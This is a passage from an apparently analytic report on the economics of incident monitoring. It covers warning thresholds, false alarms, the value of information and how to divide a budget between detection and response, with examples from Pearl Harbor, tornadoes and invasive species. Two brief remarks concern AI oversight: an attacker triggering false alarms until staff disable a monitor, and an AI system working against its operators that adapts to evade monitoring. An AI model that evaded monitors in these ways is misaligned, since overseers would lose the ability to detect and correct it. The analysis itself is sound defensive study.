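On 26 November a US listening station reported that the carriers were still in Japanese waters. After that, the Navy intercepted no radio signals it could attribute to them, and naval intelligence concluded that they were in port. But two US commanders in Hawaii had warned in March that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without warning from intelligence, so the silence could also have meant that the carriers were on their way.

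Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore treat silence as evidence about where the fleet was. For each half-day, they assume an 80% chance of silence if the carriers were in home waters or out of range of any target, 50% if they were near a target, and 20% if they were near China or Japan's Pacific island territories, where US analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. They also allow for the possibility that both US listening stations had failed, in which case silence would not be evidence of the fleet's location. As the silence continued, an imminent attack on Manila Bay became less likely, because the fleet had probably gone elsewhere, and the probability of an attack on Oahu slowly rose.

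The decision to warn also requires estimates of the losses from an attack and from an alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert, including the training missed if the fleet went to sea, at 0.00001. They assume that the response would take two days, and they discount future losses by 1.5% a day because US commanders wanted to delay war until reinforcements had reached the Philippines.

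With these figures, the best time to warn of an attack on Oahu was 2 December, five days before it happened. The probability that day of an attack there within the next week was too small to see on the graph. Even on 5 December, the probability of an attack within four days was only about 0.5%. Manila Bay remained a much more likely target throughout, but the assumed loss at Oahu was so large that even a tiny probability justified a warning. Under the threshold rule, a response that costs one hundred-thousandth of the loss it averts is worth starting once the probability reaches 1 in 100,000.

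The costs are the weakest part of the reconstruction. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how commanders weighed an alert against an attack, and they admit that they based their costs and lead times only on their own "sense of history". They also treat the heads of the Army and the Navy as one decision maker, although the two services had separate commands. Small changes in the assumed loss affected the result more than small changes in the cost of an alert or the lead time, but a large enough change in the cost of an alert would also matter. If an alert cost 1% of the loss, the threshold would be 1%, and the four-day probability was still below that on 5 December. The case illustrates well how a small probability can justify an alarm, but it is weak evidence that the Navy should have raised one on 2 December.

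### False alarms, lead time and memory

A commander who used a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for every conceivable attack would raise alarms constantly, and people would soon stop taking them seriously. The Pearl Harbor calculation leaves this effect out. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) had included it in an earlier model by accounting for people's memory of how good previous alerts were.

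In a later account, Paté-Cornell gives the example of a smoke alarm. People may switch off one that sounds too often, but a less sensitive one leaves them less time to act. To set the alarm well, a designer needs to know how often the danger arises and how bad it is, how readily people respond after their experience of true and false alerts, and how much they can do with the lead time. For a real threat,

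average loss averted = P(people respond) × loss averted if they respond

Suppose a sensitive detector warns early enough for the wholesaler to avert 90, but staff have seen so many false alarms that they act on only half of the alerts. The wholesaler then averts 45 on average. A stricter setting warns later, so a response averts only 70, but if staff act on 80% of the alerts, the average is 56. The stricter setting also saves money on false alarms.

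Missed alarms reduce trust as well, so raising the threshold for an alarm doesn't always improve the response. People also need to know what to do when they receive an alert. Paté-Cornell criticised the US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which were in use at the time, because it was unclear what they meant or how anyone should respond.

Roulston and Smith calculated how much a forecaster should raise the warning threshold to keep people's trust. In their simplest case, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at a 10% probability gets 10% compliance. They also assume that forecasts of every probability are equally common. If responding costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost-loss rule would put it close to zero.

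The benefit of a higher threshold varies a lot. When responding costs 1% of the loss, confident forecasts are common and false alarms only mildly discourage people from complying, the best threshold is about 30%. Using it instead of 1% cuts expected costs by more than half. But when the danger is rare and people have little patience with false alarms, the saving is under 5%, because people would act only on near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the actual relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

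### Evidence from tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service keeps detailed records of them, so researchers can compare places where false alarms are common with places where they are rarer. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, did this with a regression on deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They explain the method in a later chapter, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010). For each of almost 21,000 tornadoes, they calculated what share of the state's warnings over the previous 12 months had been false. They adjusted for the tornado's strength, the time of day, the number of mobile homes, the lead time and other factors.

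In the 2009 study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect held when Simmons and Sutter calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. The 2010 estimate was somewhat smaller, with expected deaths rising 10% for an increase of one standard deviation, or about 12 percentage points.

The 2009 study also found that false alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size. Forecasters who warn more readily catch more tornadoes, but the extra false alarms offset the benefit. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by trading more false alarms for better detection, or the reverse. But better equipment did help, and Sutter and Simmons report that Doppler radar, installed in the 1990s, raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35% to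 60% and the average lead time from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes. The false-alarm ratio fell slightly, and expected deaths fell by 45%.

Longer notice of tornadoes helped only up to a point. Compared with no warning, a lead time of 6 to 10 minutes cut expected deaths by 51%, and 11 to 15 minutes cut them by 31%. With more than 15 minutes, deaths were higher than with no warning, which Sutter and Simmons attribute to a few very deadly tornadoes that forecasters had anticipated. Lead times beyond 15 minutes hardly reduced injuries further, probably because people can take cover quickly.

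Casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, so a few storms can strongly affect the results for deaths. Cho and Kurdzo's later *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* partly supports the finding. It used data from 1998 to 2017 and again found more casualties where false alarms were common. It estimated that having a warning reduced casualties by 55%, but found no clear effect of lead time.

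Surveys disagree about whether frequent false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to report having taken protective action during recent severe weather. But people had little idea of the ratio where they lived. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. The researchers urged caution about the result. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual ratio and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to act.

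Together, the studies make it likely that false warnings have some effect on casualties, but they don't establish how. If people don't know how often local warnings are false, they can't be consciously discounting them at the right rate. Factors the regressions left out could also explain part of the difference between places.

### From tornado warnings to AI alerts

Unlike a household under a tornado warning, an employee who handles AI alerts is paid to respond and may see more alerts in a day than a household sees in a year. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning was false. An employee who investigates an alert usually finds out, so the employee's memory of false alarms could be stronger and more accurate.

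Trained people on duty can still ignore alarms. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) describes how three intruders got into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee in 2012. They set off an alarm, but security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. Officers inside the building heard the intruders hammering on the wall and assumed they were maintenance workers. At a Boston hospital in 2010, ten nurses on duty couldn't recall hearing the alarms as a patient's heart slowed and stopped over 20 minutes. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the crew had kept the gas alarm in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night.

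These cases are closer to AI monitoring than tornado warnings are, but Dillon and colleagues chose them because something went wrong, so a company can't use them to estimate how much an extra false alarm reduces the chance of a response. The tornado regressions do estimate an effect of false alarms, but for warnings that are false about three-quarters of the time. Alerts about rare AI threats could be false much more often. If the wholesaler's prior were 1% instead of 10%, 89% of its alerts would be false, and the tornado results may not apply at that rate.

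False alarms don't change how an automatic cut-off responds, but the people who can disable it remember them. An attacker could exploit this by triggering false alarms until staff turned the monitor off, a risk that doesn't exist with tornadoes. The 12% to 29% figure is therefore a reason for AI companies to take false alarms seriously, but it is not suitable for their own calculations. A company could instead record how often and how quickly its staff act on alerts, and check whether this changes after a run of false ones.

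More precise alerts can reduce the cost of false alarms without making a monitor less sensitive. Sutter and Simmons value the time people spend under tornado warnings at $3 billion a year, almost two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes. In 2007 the Weather Service began issuing warnings for the area around a storm instead of whole counties. In tests, this cut the area under warning by 70% to 75% and still covered the people at risk. Similarly, if the wholesaler's detector could identify which supplier's invoices were suspicious, the company might hold only those payments. If that cut the cost of responding from 20 to 10, the threshold would fall from 22% to 11% for the fast response and from 67% to 33% for the slow one. A single alert would then justify the slow response too.

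## What better detection is worth

The wholesaler's detector costs money to run, and the head of finance needs to know how much to pay for its readings. A reading is worth something only if it could change what she does.

### The value of perfect and imperfect information

Decision theorists worked out how to price information in the 1950s and 1960s. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls drawing the problem as a four-step tree for his business students. The decision maker chooses whether to run a test, sees the result, chooses an action and learns the true state of the world. For the wholesaler, these steps are paying for a reading, seeing whether there is an alert, choosing whether to respond, and finding out whether the threat was real. The analyst works backwards from the last step, picking the best action after each possible result, and then asks whether the test is worth its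 price.

Without a signal, the decision maker has to choose one action for all possible states:

L(no signal) = min over actions of [sum over states of P(state) × loss(action, state)]

With a signal, she can choose a different action after each result:

L(signal) = sum over signals of P(signal) × min over actions of [sum over states of P(state | signal) × loss(action, state)]

If the signal always revealed the true state, she could choose the best action for each one:

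L(perfect) = sum over states of P(state) × min over actions of loss(action, state)

The *value of imperfect information* is L(no signal) − L(signal), and the *value of perfect information* is L(no signal) − L(perfect). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted by Howard and Matheson (1984) in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, describes perfect information as the services of a clairvoyant. Perfect information is unavailable in practice, but its value is an upper limit on what any real test could be worth, and is usually easier to calculate than the value of the test itself.

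The founders of the field measured this value in three ways. Schlaifer used the expected gain in money. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in 1961), used the expected gain in utility, which allows for a dislike of risk. Howard used the highest price worth paying. All three give the same answer for a company that cares only about its average losses, as the wholesaler does here. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that they can conflict in a company that dislikes risk. If each department reports the value of its own monitors in utility, headquarters may rank the monitors differently than it would by price, so it is safer to report prices.

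### The wholesaler's detector

The figures are the same as before. There is a 10% chance of a threat, which causes a loss of $100,000 if nobody stops it. A response costs $20,000 and averts $90,000 of the loss if it is fast and $30,000 if it is slow. The detector alerts in 60% of weeks with a threat and 5% of weeks without one.

With no detector, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10% × 100, or 10. The expected loss would be 20 + 10% × 10, or 21, from always using the fast response, and 20 + 10% × 70, or 27, from always using the slow one. Doing nothing is therefore best whichever response is available, and the expected loss is 10.

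With the detector and the fast response, the company should respond to alerts and otherwise do nothing. The expected loss has three parts:

- The detector alerts with probability 6% + 4.5%, or 10.5%, so responses cost 10.5% × 20 = 2.1.
- A real threat produces an alert with probability 6%, and the response leaves a loss of 10, which adds 0.6.
- The detector misses a real threat with probability 4%, which adds 4% × 100 = 4.

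The total is 6.7, so the detector is worth 10 − 6.7, or 3.3.

With the slow response, the loss remaining after a real alert is 70 instead of 10. Responding to alerts would cost 2.1 + 4.2 + 4 = 10.3, which is more than the expected loss of 10 from ignoring them. The detector is therefore worth nothing, because the company should not respond whether or not there is an alert.

| Expected loss | Slow response | Fast response |
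|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10 | 10 |
| Detector | 10 | 6.7 |
| Perfect detector | 9 | 3 |

A company with no detector and a slow response gains nothing by improving only one of them. Alerts aren't worth acting on when the response is slow, and using the fast response every week without a detector would mean spending 20 to prevent an expected loss of only 9 (10% × 90). Together, the detector and the fast response save 3.3, so if each costs 1, buying both leaves the company 1.3 better off. A manager who considered either purchase alone would reject it, which could easily happen where the monitoring and operations teams have separate budgets.

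The calculation is for a single reading. With weekly readings, the detector may catch a threat next week that it missed this week, so the company can't add up the values of successive readings.

Howard found a similar effect with two pieces of information. In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost could be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million. The best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit by only $10,000, while learning the rival bid would raise it by $281,000. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract. Learning both would add $302,000, more than the two separate gains combined.

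### When one improvement is worth buying alone

When the best choice without a signal is to do nothing, the value of a detector is

P(threat) × hit rate × (loss averted − cost) − P(no threat) × false-alarm rate × cost

or zero if this is negative. With the fast response, that is 4.2 − 0.9 = 3.3. If the prior probability of a threat is high enough, the company should respond even without a detector, and the detector's value then comes from avoiding unnecessary responses. The table shows how much each improvement saves compared with having no detector and a slow response.

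| Prior probability of a threat | Detector alone | Fast response alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 7 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 25 | 25 |

At 20%, an alert is convincing enough to justify even the slow response, so the detector has a little value on its own. At 30%, the fast response is worth using every week, but the two improvements still save more together than the sum of their separate savings. At 50%, the company should respond even after a week without an alert, so the detector adds nothing to the fast response and the two improvements have become substitutes.

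The last row also shows that a better response can make information less valuable. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites Hilton's 1981 proof that giving a decision maker more options doesn't always make information more valuable.

With the fast response, the detector has value if the prior is between about 2% and 40%. Its value peaks at 8.6 when the prior is 22%, the threshold at which responding and doing nothing are equally good. Even a modest signal can change the decision at that point. Bickel reports proofs that, for a broad class of choices between two actions, information is most valuable when the two actions are equally good.

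The costs matter as much as the prior. Suppose the prior is 10% again, but the response costs 10 instead of 20. The detector alone is now worth about 0.8, while the fast response alone is still worth nothing. If the response costs only 5, the detector alone is worth 1.3, the fast response alone 4 and both together 4.9. Making the response cheaper can therefore justify a detector at first, then remove most of the reason for one if the cost keeps falling. Higher stakes can also remove the reason for a detector. In the earlier case of a loss of 1,000, the company should respond even without an alarm, so the detector would add nothing.

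The formula can also show which improvement to a detector is worth more. With the fast response, catching every threat raises the value of the wholesaler's detector from 3.3 to 6.1, while halving its false alarms raises it only to 3.75, even though halving false alarms does more to make an alert convincing. This is because each extra threat caught saves 70 and each false alarm avoided saves only 20. With the slow response, a caught threat saves only 10, so halving the false alarms is slightly better, giving the detector a value of 0.15 compared with 0.1 for catching every threat. A company therefore needs to know how well it can respond before it decides how to improve its detector.

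### Estimating the value of an imperfect test

The value of perfect information is an unreliable guide to the value of a test. Bickel gives the example of an oil company that expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. The survey costs less than perfect information is worth, but that does not show it is worth buying. Nor does the correlation of 0.5 mean that the survey is worth half as much as perfect information, or about $2 million.

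Both arguments are wrong. Bickel's formula values the survey at about $0.83 million to a risk-neutral company, less than half its price. The value is low because the company already leans towards drilling, and a weak signal will seldom be bad enough to change its decision. If the company had been indifferent between drilling and not drilling, the survey would have been worth half as much as perfect information. One could make the same mistake with the wholesaler's detector and the slow response, where perfect information is worth 1 but the actual detector is worth nothing.

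In standard decision theory, a free signal can't have a negative value, because the decision maker can always ignore it. This result assumes that she has definite probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that when probabilities are ambiguous, information can have a negative value for some decision makers, depending on their attitude to ambiguity. That is a reason for caution with AI incidents, where priors are often little more than guesses. Alerts also take time to investigate, and false ones reduce trust, so even a monitor that costs nothing to buy can leave a company worse off.

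### Actions that cannot be undone

Information about a permanent action has to arrive before the decision, because the decision maker can't change course afterward. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Claude Henry (1974) studied irreversible environmental decisions such as developing wild land. They showed that when people may learn more later, keeping the land undeveloped has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this *quasi-option value*.

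Suppose the wholesaler still has its old manual payment system and is thinking of scrapping it. There is an 80% chance that the AI agent is sound, in which case scrapping the manual system saves 20, including 4 in the first month. There is a 20% chance that the agent has a serious fault, in which case the company loses 60 because it has nothing to fall back on. The expected gain from scrapping the system now is 80% × 20 − 20% × 60, or 4, so it looks worthwhile.

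But an audit next month will reveal whether the agent is sound. If the company waits and scraps the manual system only after a good result, it gives up the first month's saving but avoids the loss of 60. Its expected gain is 80% × 16, or 12.8. Waiting a month without an audit and then scrapping the system would have an expected gain of only 0.8, so the quasi-option value is 12.8 − 0.8, or 12. Investment economists often use Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure instead, which compares waiting for the audit with the best choice the company could make today. That choice has an expected gain of 4, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 12.8 − 4, or 8.8. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth if the decision maker waits, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net advantage of waiting.

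If the company could restore the manual system after a bad audit and lose only 5, it should scrap it now, for an expected gain of 80% × 20 − 20% × 5, or 15. The audit would still be valuable, but the company wouldn't need to wait for it. An AI developer can't undo publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because anyone can keep a copy. Offering the model through the developer's own servers is easier to reverse, so tests that finish after the launch can still help.

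According to Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investment that can't be undone is worth making only when the cost of delaying it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The wholesaler is therefore right to wait for the audit unless the month's delay costs more than 15 of the 20 that scrapping the system would save.

The argument for waiting is less straightforward once a threat may be developing, because the harm can be permanent too. The OECD makes the general point that both the benefits lost and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. A company may never recover money sent to a fraudster, but it can restart a suspended agent the next day. Here irreversibility is a reason to act early, provided the company can undo the action.

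Suppose the wholesaler can suspend its agent for one day at a cost of 1, and checking the invoices that day will show for certain whether the threat is real. If it is, the company goes on to the full response, which costs 20 and averts 90, a net gain of 70. The one-day hold is worth using when P(threat) × 70 > 1, or when the probability is above 1.4%, compared with 22% for going straight to the full response. At the 10% prior, the hold and the check together are worth 6, almost twice as much as the detector. Real checks are less reliable, but short, reversible holds look especially useful where harm happens too fast for anyone to investigate first.

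Irreversibility doesn't always favour caution. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that it does for all-or-nothing decisions and when benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, including whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but that it can fail if people strongly prefer steady benefits over time.

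### Prevention, response and uncertain sensors

So far the chance of a threat has been fixed, but a company can also spend money on lowering it. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025), in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, model a defender who divides a fixed budget between preventing cyberattacks and cleaning up after them. The defender first decides how much to spend on protecting each computer. The chance that an attack succeeds is

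attacker's effort / (attacker's effort + spending on prevention)

Sensors then report which computers seem compromised. They have known rates of hits and false alarms, and the defender uses Bayes' rule to update the probability for each computer. Finally, the defender spends the rest of the budget on recovery. More spending shortens the expected recovery time, but with diminishing returns:

expected recovery time = 1 + ε / (existing defences + spending on recovery)

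Here ε is a constant that sets how quickly extra spending helps. The defender wants to minimise the total time computers spend compromised, weighted by each computer's value.

The first theorem is that better sensors shift money from response to prevention. A good sensor keeps the defender from wasting recovery money on safe computers, so a smaller response budget is enough. A second theorem is that sensors are worth nothing when they alert equally often for safe and compromised computers, that their value rises with the hit rate when there are no false alarms, and that it falls as false alarms increase when the hit rate is perfect.

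Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues conclude that sensors help mainly by encouraging prevention, not by making the response more precise. This seems too strong. Their third theorem holds the chances of compromise fixed, so prevention can't change, but sensors still reduce the expected cost, entirely by helping to send recovery money to the right computers.

The third theorem concerns which threats make sensors most valuable, measured by the percentage by which perfect sensors reduce the expected cost compared with having no useful sensors. In a numerical example with two computers, the reduction is largest when one of them has about a 10% chance of being compromised. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues call such a threat "weak but plausible". Without a sensor, the defender would set aside little recovery money for that computer and would be badly prepared if the attack succeeded. If compromise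 were almost certain, the defender would set the money aside even without a sensor.

The theorem as stated puts the maximum in the limit as the probability approaches zero. But it also states that the benefit rises extremely steeply there, which can't be true of a function that is already at its peak. The numerical example is more convincing, and a simple case supports it. Take two equally valuable computers with no existing defences and a recovery budget equal to ε, and suppose the second has a 10% chance of being compromised. The model's formulas then give these savings from perfect sensors:

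| Chance that the first computer is compromised | Reduction in expected cost | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 22% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 16% | 0.42 |

The percentage peaks near 10%, but the amount saved keeps rising, because a more likely attack leaves more damage to reduce. Someone deciding how much to pay for a sensor should look at the amount, so the result doesn't show that a company should spend most on detecting unlikely threats. The wholesaler's detector is also most useful against fairly unlikely threats, but for a different reason. The company pays 20 for any response, so very unlikely threats aren't worth responding to even after an alert. In the sensor model, by contrast, the defender has already committed the recovery money and can move it in small amounts.

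The model makes several other assumptions that matter for AI incidents. It assumes that sensors cost nothing, so it can't show how much of a budget to spend on them. It also assumes that signals arrive immediately, that the defender knows exactly how reliable they are, and that an attack on one computer doesn't spread to another. The attacker's effort is fixed and known in advance, and Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

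### Opponents who adapt

Other models let the opponent choose a strategy too. In a *General Lotto game*, two players divide limited resources among contested sites, and whoever commits more to a site wins it. *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf, 2024) gives one player a chance of seeing how much the other has committed before choosing its own commitment. In *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (2024), one player learns only whether the opponent's commitment is above a threshold. The player has to choose an informative threshold, because one that is zero or very high reveals nothing.

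Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues note that earlier work on Lotto games found information most valuable against a stronger or more targeted opponent, the reverse of their own result. The different set-ups could explain this. An opponent in a Lotto game can vary its moves to stay unpredictable, and information removes some of that advantage. In the sensor model, the attacker isn't trying to be unpredictable, and the sensor only reveals which attacks succeeded.

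Money spent on information leaves a player with less to fight with. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) finds that free information always improves the informed player's result. When information costs a fifth of that player's budget, buying it can make the player worse off.

The right kind of model depends on the incident. A fraudster, or an AI system working against its operators, might change its behaviour to avoid a monitor, but an ordinary software fault doesn't. If a fraudster learned how the wholesaler's detector worked and cut its hit rate from 60% to 20%, the detector's value with the fast response would fall from 3.3 to 0.5. Below a hit rate of about 13%, it would be worth nothing. However, a detector that deters fraudsters saves money without raising an alert, and neither the wholesaler's calculation nor the sensor model includes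 that benefit.

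## Dividing a fixed budget between detection and response

In the earlier calculations, the wholesaler either had a detector or didn't, and responded either quickly or slowly. Most budgets allow finer choices, such as another hour a week of reading logs or another engineer on call. How to divide the money depends on whether the threat reacts to the defence. A software fault doesn't react, so it is the simpler case.

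### The square-root rule

Suppose a company spends x on detection and y on response, in thousands of dollars a month, and doubling either amount halves the delay it pays for. Then, in days,

total delay = a/x + b/y

where a and b show how hard it is to notice an incident and how hard it is to end one. For now, b covers both deciding and acting.

Moving a small sum from response to detection shortens the first delay at a rate of a/x² and lengthens the second at a rate of b/y². The company should keep moving money until the two rates are equal, which gives

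x/y = √(a/b)

least total delay = (√a + √b)² / budget

With a = 9, b = 1 and a budget of 10, three possible splits compare as follows.

| Detection, response | Days to notice | Days to decide and act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 7.5, 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 9, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If an incident is nine times as hard to notice as to end, the company should spend three times as much on detection as on response. Dividing the budget 9 to 1 makes the two delays equal but does no better than an even split. If the company treats deciding as a third stage, it should divide the money among all three in proportion to the square roots of their difficulties.

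The split doesn't need to be exact, because any detection budget between 7 and 8 gives a total delay within 2% of the minimum. A company that wrongly believed a was only four times b would spend 6.7 on detection and 3.3 on response, and its total delay would be 1.65 days instead of 1.6.

A company can estimate a and b from its own records by multiplying each delay by what it spends on shortening it. The wholesaler took ten days to notice its first incident and four to decide and act. If it was spending $3,000 a month on detection and the same on response, it would minimize the total delay by moving only about $700 a month from response to detection, even though detection took more than twice as long. That would cut the total from 14 days to 13.3.

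The form a/x is more than a convenience. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive a similar relationship for software that checks an AI agent at regular intervals:

average detection delay = interval × (1/2 + ln(1/false-alarm level) / information per check)

Halving the interval between checks halves the delay and, if every check costs the same, doubles the cost. The information per check measures how clearly one check separates a violation from normal behaviour. With one unit of information per check, the average delay is 5.1 intervals at a false-alarm level of 1% and 7.4 intervals at 0.1%. Lowering the false-alarm level from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes incidents harder to notice, raising *a* by 45%. Under the square-root rule, the ratio of detection spending to response spending should then rise by about 20%.

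Additional detection spending doesn't always keep reducing noise at this rate. If a company buys copies of one monitor and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, five copies cut the noise variance in their combined reading to 44% of a single monitor's, and no number of copies can cut it below 30%. A company with no detection budget will also still notice some incidents, because customers complain and accountants spot odd payments, but the formula assumes it notices none. In the example, if this free detection were equivalent to spending 30 on detection, the whole budget of 10 should go to response.

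### When response has a deadline

To make full use of an advance warning, the company has to decide and act within the lead time, so it must spend at least b divided by the lead time on response. With b = 1 and a lead time of six hours, or a quarter of a day, that is 4. Spending less lets some harm through and spending more prevents no further harm, so the remaining 6 can go on detection, to raise the share of threats that produce a warning.

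With a full day's lead time, the company would need to spend only 1 on response, leaving 9 for detection. With two hours, it would need to spend 12 on response, which is more than the whole budget, so it couldn't prevent all the harm however it divided the money.

Another kind of deadline starts when the incident does. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitoring can contain a reversible harm only if

average detection delay + reaction delay < escape time

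where the escape time is how long the system takes to drift out of its safe limits. The violation must also be visible to the monitors, and normal behaviour must seldom breach the limits by itself.

If the escape time is 1.8 days, the best split in the example meets the condition, with a total of 1.6 days. Any detection budget between about 5.8 and 8.7 also meets it, but an even split fails. If the escape time is 1.5 days, every split fails, and the company needs a total budget of at least 16/1.5, or about 10.7. The extra 0.7 is worth little when each day adds the same amount of harm, but here it could decide whether the company contains the incident.

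The condition uses an average, so a company that barely meets it will still miss the deadline in many incidents. If the total delay followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.6 days, about a third of incidents would take longer than 1.8 days. A cautious company would want a larger margin.

### Holding money back until beliefs firm up

The company may not know which kind of threat it faces. Suppose it is equally likely to face a fault that is hard to notice and easy to stop (a = 9, b = 1) or one that is easy to notice and hard to stop (a = 1, b = 9). An even split gives a delay of 2.0 days in both cases. If the company could learn which fault it faces before spending anything, the delay would be 1.6 days.

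The company can get the full benefit of waiting while holding back only part of its budget. Both cases call for at least 2.5 on detection and 2.5 on response, so it can spend that much now and keep 5 in reserve. When it learns which fault it has, it can spend the reserve where it is needed.

The benefit of the reserve depends on how much it can buy when spent late. If the company had to pay contractors double at short notice, the reserve would buy only 2.5 and the delay would be 2.2 days, worse than an even split from the start. A reserve of this size is worthwhile only if money spent late buys at least 62.5% of what it would have bought at the start. The reserve therefore suits things the company can obtain quickly, such as overtime or computing power, but is poorly suited to a trained response team, which takes time to build.

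A weak signal also reduces the benefit. If the evidence makes the company only 80% sure which fault it faces, the best split gives an expected delay of 1.88 days and achieves less than a third of the possible improvement. The company would then need a reserve of only about 2.6.

In the sensor model described earlier, the defender holds the recovery money in reserve until the sensors report. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues' recovery formula leads to another square-root rule. For computers with no existing defences, each one's share of the money should be proportional to the square root of the product of its value and its probability of compromise. If two equally valuable computers have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the first should get three-quarters of the reserve. Giving the first the whole reserve would leave the second without any means of recovery.

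Detection can also free part of the budget for response. Many models of invasive species assume that a survey team keeps searching for all its planned hours even after it finds the pest. Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy (2014), in *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection*, argue that teams more often stop searching and start managing the site. A plan that allows for this uses a different survey design and should be more efficient. Similarly, once a company has confirmed an AI incident, some of the people who were searching for it may be able to help end it.

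### What invasive species and tree disease show

Ecologists have modelled how to divide effort between looking for a pest and removing it. In *Balancing Monitoring and Management in the Adaptive Management of an Invasive Species*, Thompson, Olden and Converse (2025) simulated ten years of work against flowering rush, an invasive plant, along 65 km of the Columbia River. Crews had 20, 40 or 60 hours a week, for four weeks a year, to travel between 40 stretches of river, search for the plant and pull it out by hand.

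Each strategy had a target chance of detecting the plant in an infested stretch (25%, 50% or 75%) and a target chance of clearing it (50% or 75%). Thompson and colleagues ran every strategy under 200 sets of assumptions about the plant's growth and the crews' effectiveness. They scored each stretch 0 if it was empty, 1 if lightly infested and 2 if heavily infested. The table gives the average score after ten years under the best strategy for each budget.

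| Hours a week | Established invasion | New invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The best strategies mostly aimed for a 50% chance of detection and a 75% chance of clearance. Searching each stretch more thoroughly would have left crews less time to visit and clear others. The study tested no clearance target above 75%, so a higher one might have done better. These targets are probabilities, so they don't translate directly into shares of a budget.

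Extra monitoring didn't always help, even when it used none of the budgeted hours. With 20 hours a week and an established invasion, adding volunteers' sightings to an otherwise identical strategy worsened the average score from 0.617 to 0.630 (lower is better). The volunteers recorded only whether they saw the plant, not how much of it there was, so the computer model tended to overestimate the infestation and crews spent too long in places that looked worse than they were. With 40 hours a week, the same data improved the score slightly, from 0.416 to 0.409. The strategies that controlled the plant best rarely produced the least biased estimates of where it was, so the accuracy of monitoring is a poor guide to how much harm remains.

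Too much detection can do more damage when a threat spreads quickly. Ndeffo Mbah and Gilligan (2010), in *Balancing Detection and Eradication for Control of Epidemics*, modelled sudden oak death, a disease that spreads from infected bay laurels to oaks in Californian forests. One budget paid for finding infected laurels and cutting them down. They compared four detection rates:

- At 0.01, crews missed most infected trees, and the epidemic ran almost as if nobody had intervened.
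- At 0.1, they brought it under control.
- At 0.2, they contained it at first, but it later outgrew the money left for cutting.
- At 0.5, they found most infected trees but could afford to cut down only a few, so the result was again close to having no control.

Small errors matter little under the square-root rule, but they matter more in this model because trees that crews have found but not yet cut down keep infecting others. A backlog of incidents at an AI company could do the same if the faulty agents were still running and affecting other systems. In the model, the best detection rate also fell as the budget shrank. The model assumes that crews can cut down a tree as soon as they have found it and paid for its removal, so it shows the effect of limited capacity, not of slow decisions.

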